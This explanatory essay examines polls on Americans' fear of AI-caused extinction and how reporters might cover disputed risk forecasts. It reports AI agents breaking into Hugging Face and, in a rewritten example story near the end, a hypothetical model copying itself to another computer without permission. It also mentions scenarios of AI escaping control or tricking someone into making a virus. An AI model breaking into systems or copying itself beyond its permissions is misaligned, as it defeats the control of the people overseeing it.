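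A person can accept the warning and still rank it below other problems. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement was that other things mattered more. Agreement with the same statement could not rise much among the Harvard audience, because 93 percent already agreed before the talk. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73 to 85 percent.

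A brief warning changes support for policy less than campaigners might hope. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans a sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Fifty-five percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read no warning and 59 percent of those who read a positive sentence. The AI safety advocate Noah Wilson reported a far larger effect from a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Eighty percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But they were reporting their own change of mind, and may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. At Harvard, where people answered the same question before and after, only a third raised their estimate of the risk.

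Engagious found that participants in its first round supported six policies, including incident reports and an off switch, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. Campaigners for those policies may not need to persuade the public that AI could kill everyone, but campaigners for a ban on superintelligence probably do, because the case for a ban depends on that danger.

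## What do opinion polls show, and how much depends on the question?

In polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters. Differences in the questions probably explain most of that range. YouGov, a British polling company, asked Americans a nearly identical question several times from 2023, and the result in April 2026 was almost the same as the first. It is harder to tell whether opinion changed after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026.

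### What the September polls asked

The London research firm Public First (not the American super PAC of the same name) polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026 about the risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Another 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent none, according to *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report from 72news.ru. The rest presumably didn't know.

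Politico got its headline figure by counting everyone who answered "moderate" or higher. An editor could have used the same answers to report that 37 percent of Americans see at least a significant risk, or that 78 percent see some risk. The reported options also include nothing between "moderate" and "very small", so someone who thought the risk was small had to choose one of those. And "moderate" doesn't correspond to any number. One person might call a 1 percent chance of extinction moderate because so much is at stake, while another might reserve the word for 30 percent.

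Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". The combined 73 percent is ten points higher than Politico's figure, but Quinnipiac's question is easier to agree with. AI could threaten human survival without causing extinction, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be concerned because it would be so bad.

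The 73 percent also doesn't measure belief in AI that escapes human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people misusing it. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could be among Quinnipiac's 73 percent and still reject Coxon's warning.

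### Why similar questions get different answers

Three earlier polls got lower figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a British blog post, reports a Yahoo News and YouGov poll from October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll for the American magazine The Argument. YouGov (2026) asked its own question that spring.

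| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025; 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
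| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026; adults | Concern that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The differences between the polls in the table are much more likely to come from their wording than from real swings in public fear, which would have had to halve by June 2026 and then more than double by the end of September. "Destroy humanity", "go extinct" and "threaten human survival" probably mean different things to people, and being concerned about something is different from expecting it.

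People who are unsure also affect the totals. In YouGov's poll, 18 percent chose "not sure", while only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's sample gave no answer. Leaving those people out would raise YouGov's figure from 45 percent to 54 and Quinnipiac's from 73 to 74, so the gap would shrink from 28 points to 20.

Answer options matter at least as much in questions about policy. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48 percent chose a pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent chose to slow down, while only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. Some of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered. Politico's pause option also described AI as already "good enough", according to SmarterArticles,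 so someone who was simply content with today's chatbots might have picked it.

A question can also suggest its own answer. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the advocacy group Demand Progress published, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave weapons and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes. It's hard to see how anyone could confidently say no, since people can use almost any tool dangerously. The Yahoo poll also found that 63 percent believed AI is likely to become too advanced for humans to control. An advocate could quote 63 percent from three polls as if they agreed, although one was about dangerous uses, one about loss of control and one about the destruction of humanity.

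Naming AI may also affect the answers. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41 percent were concerned, slightly fewer than the 45 percent who were concerned about AI that April. Concern about any technology should be at least as high as concern about AI alone, because nuclear weapons are also a technology. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a named danger is probably easier to imagine.

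The order of questions may also affect the answers. YouGov asked the extinction question third of three in April 2023, but last of 30 published questions in April 2026, after others about deepfakes, surveillance, harmful weapons, conscious machines and the use of deadly force. Those earlier questions might have made people more fearful, or made extinction seem far-fetched next to more familiar harms. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of the sample the extinction question first.

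### Why a common worry can still rank low

Few people pick AI when a poll limits how many dangers they can choose. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34 percent and a pandemic with 26 percent. In YouGov's comparison of Western countries, 9 to 16 percent of people picked robots or AI, while 53 to 65 percent picked nuclear war.

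These results don't contradict the finding that 45 percent are concerned about AI. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic at 3 percent each and from AI at 2 percent. That person could honestly tell a pollster that AI is a serious concern, but would leave it out if allowed to pick only three threats. Similarly, extinction came last in the Seismic Foundation's test of campaign messages because people had to choose the most and least compelling ones.

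Jain's poll most clearly shows the difference between believing in a risk and making it a priority. In it, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Because 25 percent thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2 percent did both. Roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely therefore ranked AI as a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general. The estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, but it suggests that believing in the danger has little effect on what people want politicians to work on first. Jain's title goes too far in saying that such voters "don't care", because people who can pick only two issues may also care about others.

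SmarterArticles draws a similar conclusion from worse evidence. It treats AI's absence from Gallup's March 2026 list of 16 national worries as a sign that AI doesn't worry people much. But Gallup chose the list, so respondents couldn't select AI. Open-ended questions avoid that problem. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 10 percent of voters described AI as frightening or dangerous in their own words, down from 16 percent in 2023.

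Other fears about AI rank much higher than extinction does. Chapman University in California surveys Americans each year about what they fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" came third in the latest survey, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Chapman published the results in October but collected the answers in the spring, so the events of September could not have affected them.

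### Did opinion move after September 2026?

SmarterArticles says the September warnings "did move the numbers", but its two figures, Yahoo's 53 percent and Politico's 63 percent, come from different questions. Measuring a change requires answers to the same question from before and after the warnings, and Our World in Data, a research site, notes that such data on AI are rare.

The best series of polls on extinction is YouGov's, which asks about the end of the human race. YouGov asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and another 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reports the 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) reports the two results from 2025.

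| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% |

Most of the later polls surveyed about 1,100 people and had a margin of error of roughly four points, so a difference of less than about six points between two of them could be due to chance. The rise between late 2024 and April 2026 is therefore probably real, while the one from June 2025 to April 2026 may not be. The series began within days of the letter calling for an AI pause, when the subject was heavily covered in the news, and concern might have been lower a month earlier. Even so, the figure was about the same after three years that included the extinction statement, *AI 2027* and a bestselling book on the subject.

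In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while concern among conservatives had hardly moved, from 45 to 44. A comparison with 2023 can't isolate the effect of one month, but some of the liberals' rise may have come after April 2026. If liberals are a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds nearly five points to the national figure, and in April that figure was within three points of both readings from 2023. Any later rise could have come in May or July as easily as in September.

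Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after Coxon's resignation: whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In the university's March release, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 55 percent of Americans thought it would do more harm, compared with 53 percent in September. A month of news about extinction evidently did not make people gloomier about AI in everyday life. This doesn't rule out fear of extinction, because a person can find a chatbot useful for email and still think its successors might kill everyone.

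The October polls add less evidence than their headlines suggest. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans said so in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. A single poll can't show that this share has risen.

YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, in response to that week's warnings about AI. Later that month, almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium that warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 said the same. But people are poor judges of why they changed a habit, and some may have named the warnings because the question mentioned them. Records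 of how often they opened a chatbot would be better evidence.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the basis for a stronger test. It reports answers to the same core questions from about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again in June and July. The center recruited its panel by random sampling, whereas YouGov's panel consists of volunteers. If the center asked those questions again this winter, the results would show whether opinion had moved since the summer, though not why.

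### What else could have changed people's minds?

Americans were turning against AI before Coxon became known. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by mid-2026, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by SmarterArticles. Jobs are a likely reason. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent by March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). That 14-point rise is larger than any change between consecutive polls in YouGov's extinction series.

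Data centres may also help explain why liberals have become more concerned about extinction. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that 65 percent of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed having one in their community, most often because of electricity costs and water use. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes an Associated Press poll in which about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, which resembles the rise in liberals' concern about extinction. Perhaps liberals came to distrust AI companies over electricity and water, and then found it easier to believe that AI could cause extinction. Or they may have turned against the companies because President Trump supports them.

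The security incidents of July 2026 are the hardest cause to separate from the warnings, because Coxon and other insiders cited the incidents as evidence. Quinnipiac's introduction to its September results also mentions "rogue AI agents". A poll in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face but before Coxon resigned, could have helped separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings. Researchers could still test the effect of data centres by comparing people who live near a planned site with similar people who don't. If concern about extinction had risen equally in both groups, local anger would be a poor explanation for the rise.

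### How poll results became new frames

Politico's poll measured a belief about risk but had no question about who had caused the risk. Many reports on the poll supplied an answer to that question or changed what respondents had said.

Landymore's (2026) *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* presented an estimate of risk as an emotion. When YouGov did ask about feelings in April, 54 percent of Americans chose "cautious" and 23 percent "scared". The left-leaning Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treated the result as a sign of negative opinion "ranging from hate to fear", though people can think a technology dangerous without hating it. Common Dreams followed the figures with a senator's claim that "political corruption" had enabled the threat, which gave readers a cause and someone to blame.

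The conservative Blaze Media emphasised that left and right had "the same fear", while YouGov's headline that month was about liberals alone. Polling gives some support to both. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17 percent thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 43 percent of Harris voters saw at least a significant risk, compared with 34 percent of Trump voters.

Some outlets changed the findings by mistake. 72news.ru reported that 47.7 percent of Americans saw such risks, just after giving figures that add up to 63. The lower number is almost certainly the share who wanted a pause, which is a view about policy rather than a measure of fear. On Marketplace, a correspondent explained that Americans feared what AI might do to politics and the economy, and the presenter replied, "AI destroying the world". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could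 destroy humanity* (2026) has a headline close to Politico's question, but the article says about two thirds warned of "moderate risk", when 26 percent chose that answer and 37 percent chose a more serious one.

Politico also asked directly about two of the competing accounts. About half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. Landymore concluded that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying". But in Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, 74 percent had little or no trust in AI company leaders. Many people evidently think these executives are sincere about the danger but should not be in charge of it, which is close to what Coxon said when he resigned.

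## How could reporters cover a risk that experts dispute?

Reporters can test most forecasts by setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Reporters also have no earlier case to compare it with. Many of the best-informed sources work for AI companies or for groups that want to restrict those companies, and these sources disagree with each other. Climate reporting suggests that quoting both sides, the usual way to cover a dispute, can mislead readers.

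### The lesson from climate coverage

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 stories about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether people were contributing to it, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural changes alone could explain the warming. Someone who read a typical story would have thought that scientists were evenly divided when they mostly agreed. Another 35 percent included both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought. By "bias" Boykoff and Boykoff meant the distance between the coverage and the scientific consensus, as set out by the UN-sponsored Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

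Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research that called balance a "surrogate for validity checks", because most reporters lack the time or training to check a scientific claim themselves. Lobbyists can exploit this reliance on balance. In 1998 someone leaked a plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to spend $600,000 on influencing the media. The groups would have measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

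Hashim's *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025 on the journalism site Nieman Lab, applied the lesson to AI. He wrote that journalists "peddled both-sidesism" for decades after the climate scientist James Hansen warned the Senate in 1988. Fearing a repeat, he asked newsrooms to stop dismissing human-level AI as a marketing stunt, cover AI much more, and examine what a world with such systems should look like. He disclosed that he worked for the Tarbell Center, which pays for that kind of coverage.

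His history is a little too simple. Boykoff and Boykoff found that in 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution, as scientists did. Balanced coverage took over in 1990, after politicians replaced scientists as the most cited sources and a small group of sceptics became prominent. If coverage of AI follows the same course, false balance is a bigger danger once the subject becomes political than when experts first raise it. Extinction risk became much more political in September 2026.

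A more serious weakness in the comparison is that experts have no agreed position on AI extinction against which to measure coverage. Climate scientists had temperature records and largely agreed, so Boykoff and Boykoff could calculate how far newspapers had strayed from that agreement. Hashim's essay was also mainly about whether human-level AI was coming soon. Progress since then has made that much easier to believe, but it hasn't settled whether such AI would kill anyone.

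Even the climate study has critics. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a post on the blog Inkstain, pointed to polls in which Americans strongly accepted the scientific consensus despite the balanced coverage. A later post, *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), objected that the study mixed up what the science says with what governments should do. Boykoff and Boykoff had also counted stories about policy, found that 78 percent were balanced, and treated this as a failure because scientists wanted immediate and mandatory action. But scientists have no special authority over how much a society should pay to avoid a danger. A reporter convinced that AI could cause extinction would still owe readers a fair account of the arguments against a ban.

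Reporters can avoid much of the problem by deciding for each claim whether it needs balance. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so quoting someone who says AI can't act without instructions as an equal authority on that point would be false balance. Experts disagree about whether such agents will one day escape human control, so a reporter covering that question needs to know how expert opinion divides.

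### What do AI researchers think?

The largest survey to ask about extinction dates from 2023. Grace (2025), who leads it, explains in *FAQ* that her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The team divided several versions of the question among them at random. The median answer was 5 percent on most versions and 10 percent on one. The version that reporters quote most asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 answers to this version had a mean of 16.2 percent, and that the middle 90 percent of them ran from 0 to 70 percent.

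If five hypothetical researchers answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent, their median would be 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, the same as in the survey. A reporter could accurately write that the typical researcher says 5 percent, that the average is 16 percent, that one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 65 percent, or that another puts it at zero.

Reporters have also misinterpreted the median estimate. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created* (2024) explained a median of 5 percent by saying that half the researchers thought extinction overwhelmingly likely and the other half thought it negligible. By that reasoning, a researcher who said 10 percent would consider extinction overwhelmingly likely. Gizmodo reported that, according to leading scientists, "there's a 5% chance" that AI will wipe out humanity, which presents the median of very widely varying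 guesses as a joint finding.

Some researchers distrust the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they adopted a "doomer" perspective. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95 percent of those who started reached the end, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't dominate the sample, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because a leading question would influence everyone who read it.

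A different question can produce the opposite headline. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), from the anonymous website Intelligibberish, took its title from a University College London survey that asked researchers an open question about what worried them. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might well answer "misinformation". Grace adds that only 4 percent of those invited took part in that survey.

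Newer surveys are smaller or cover different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, covers a poll by the website Cybernews. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a poll by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

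| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts | Three biggest concerns for 2025 to 2030, from 24 risks | Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 27% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Could self-improving AI be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat, 8% not at all |
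| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | Some said 60 to 80%, some said low, some said nobody can know |

None of these shows how the 2023 answers have changed. Grace's team ran its survey again in 2024, but had not released the results when she wrote in October 2025. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* presents figures from December 2024 as coming from a more recent survey, but AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, lists its post from that month as a reanalysis of the 2023 data.

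Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", but both sides still say that experts agree with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe is a significant threat. It cites the 2023 survey, in which 38 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms people at everything. According to Vox, 58 percent put the chance of such outcomes at 5 percent or more. A campaigner can therefore say that most researchers see at least a 5 percent chance, while a sceptic can say that most see less than a 10 percent chance.

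Sceptics exaggerate too. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Prakash Narayanan puts the risk at "literally zero" and says, "All economists agree with me." But the same page links to an earlier debate in which the economist Noah Smith put the risk at 0.1 percent.

Asking chatbots for an estimate would not help. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. A reporter who tried several models would therefore see a consensus that human experts have never reached, but the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys.

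### What would better practice fix, and what would it cost?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, studied over 50 articles from five news outlets and listed common ways of exaggerating what AI can do. Several of these pitfalls also apply to extinction stories, including treating company researchers as neutral, repeating unsupported claims about future progress, and giving numbers without stating their uncertainty. But the first pitfall on their list, describing AI as acting without human supervision, is no longer always a mistake, because AI did act that way in the Hugging Face incident.

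Disclosing each source's employer, shares and funding would help with the problem of neutrality, provided reporters do it for everyone. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who calls the scenarios "sci-fi", and mentions in a few words that he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. The larger drawback is that coverage can focus on a source's connections and ignore the argument. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #189*, complained in October that opponents were attacking anyone associated with AI safety to stop its momentum. He is on the side under attack, but the risk he describes is real. Reporters could reduce that risk by disclosing only ties that give a source something to gain, then reporting what the source argues.

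Reporters can easily separate forecasts from disclosed facts. Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10 percent over the next ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the end date six years earlier and attributed the estimate to a "whistleblower", although Hubinger had revealed no wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave the right period in the article but wrote "this decade" in the summary above it. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4 percent.

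Some journalists would go further and leave most forecasts out. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic says that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now, not on hypotheticals. Applied strictly, that rule would stop newspapers from reporting any warning until it had come true. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, makes a better suggestion in the same article, that reporters go back later and check what companies promised. Reporters could do the same with warnings if they insist on claims that can be checked. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI "could" be out of control by the end of 2027 does not qualify, because no outcome can prove it wrong.

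Reporters should ask what would count as evidence. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* compares extinction forecasts with Elon Musk's plan to send people to Mars, which a reporter can at least check by asking whether he has a working vehicle. It then examines how software would kill anyone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligence could trick someone into making a virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making one is like building with Lego without instructions, and that a single misplaced piece ruins it. Readers learn more from this exchange than from another estimate of the odds of extinction, because they can see which step the experts dispute.

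Sceptics should face the same question. Liron Shapira asked Prakash Narayanan whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face break-in could change his mind. Narayanan said that he expected much crazier things to happen and still ruled out extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, were more helpful, since they tried to make predictions that would show whether they were wrong. (Arvind Narayanan is no relation to the argument for zero.)

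Smaller disasters could also serve as evidence. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. People can observe and count the smaller losses. But years without a disaster would not reassure someone who expects the first serious failure to be the last.

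Reporting a range would stop editors from choosing the most frightening number. The highest estimates in the Swedish poll of 50 people came from three mathematics professors at one university, so "80 percent" would have been a poor headline. But readers learn little from a range like "between 0 and 70 percent" except that experts disagree, and the ends of a range depend on whom a reporter counts as an expert. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" differently.

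The same number can refer to different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* sets Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction beside a 10 percent estimate from a panel of over 270 experts. The panel's figure was for more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a large enough cyberattack could cause such losses without killing anyone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather do without numerical estimates of existential risk. Their *The newsletter at a glance* lists a 2024 essay whose title calls such probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy". Grace accepts that the estimates are rough, but thinks they are worth publishing because they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. She is right about that. Because a survey is evidence of what researchers think, a reporter should give the median answer, the spread and the date,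 and say how many declined to guess. Reporters should also include both Hinton's remark that 10 percent is "not unreasonable" and his caveat that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

Too many articles either repeat a company's claims or sneer at them, and neither approach gives readers a reason to believe anything. Asking each source for the best argument against their own view would help. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* shows what a real exchange looks like by answering Narayanan and Kapoor on six specific points, including whether advanced AI would spread slowly and whether people could control it without giving it the right goals. Interviews like this take days to prepare and favour people who are good at debating. They also shouldn't become a test of whether a reporter accepts that AI is advancing quickly, since a sceptical journalist may have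 good evidence that company leaders don't act as if they believe their own warnings.

All of this is easier for reporters who understand the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a CNN article about AI that seemed to match doctors at diagnosis. The study behind it found that fewer than 1 percent of papers on such tools followed sound reporting practices. An expert at the end of the article called this the real message, and a specialist reporter would probably have opened with it.

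But specialists are expensive, and newsrooms that let a donor pay for them have another interest to disclose. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) describes a cheaper option raised at a March conference. Akshat Rathi, a climate reporter at Bloomberg, said that his newsroom's climate journalists work with other desks as well as writing their own stories. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center recommended working with academics, who can fill gaps that companies leave. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism often starts with a technology company's lowest-paid workers, who may be more willing to talk than executives.

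Rathi also called climate coverage a warning for AI reporters, but he was thinking of technology companies that promised to cut their emissions and then retreated. His example is a reason to check what companies do after they make promises, which reporters can do while also taking insiders' forecasts more seriously, as Hashim wanted.

### One story, rewritten

Suppose that a researcher called Maria Lund resigns from an AI laboratory. In an interview she guesses that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within ten years unless governments regulate it. She also reveals that one of the laboratory's models copied itself to another computer without permission in 3 of 200 tests. A newspaper might report it like this:

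> **AI has 20% chance of wiping out humanity this decade, whistleblower reveals**
>
> Experts say AI could soon kill us all. A whistleblower revealed yesterday that there is a 20 percent chance of human extinction by 2030, after her company's AI tried to escape. Sceptics dismissed the warning as marketing.

A more careful version might be:

> **AI researcher quits over extinction risk that experts dispute**
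>
> A researcher who resigned from an AI laboratory yesterday says there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years unless governments regulate it. Maria Lund, who still owns shares in the laboratory, called the figure a guess. In a 2023 survey, researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5 percent, but about one in 20 said 70 percent or more. Lund also disclosed, and the laboratory confirmed, that a model had copied itself to another computer without permission in 3 of 200 tests. Paul Reyes, a computer scientist who advises a rival company, thinks engineers can fix the fault but would worry if a model did this outside a test. Lund would worry less if the next two generations of models never did.

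| First version | New version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "20% chance" in the headline | The number appears only in the text, as a guess | In a headline it looks like a measurement |
| "This decade", "by 2030" | "Within ten years", "unless governments regulate it" | Lund gave that period and that condition |
| "Whistleblower reveals" | "Puts the chance" for the forecast, "disclosed" for the test | Only the test result was secret |
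| "Experts say" | The middle answer and the high end of a dated survey | Readers can see how far experts disagree |
| "Tried to escape" | "Copied itself" in 3 of 200 tests | The old words supply a motive and hide how rarely it happened |
| "Dismissed the warning as marketing" | A named sceptic's argument about the fault | Lund's motive has no bearing on what the model did |
| No interests mentioned | Lund's shares and Reyes's advisory work | Both sources have a stake |
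| No test of either view | What would change each person's mind | A reporter can check later |

The new version still has a frame, since it leads with a resignation rather than the test. It is also more than three times as long, and its headline would probably attract fewer readers. An editor short of space might cut the last sentence first, but a reporter returning to the story in two years would need it to compare what Lund and Reyes expected with what the models had done.
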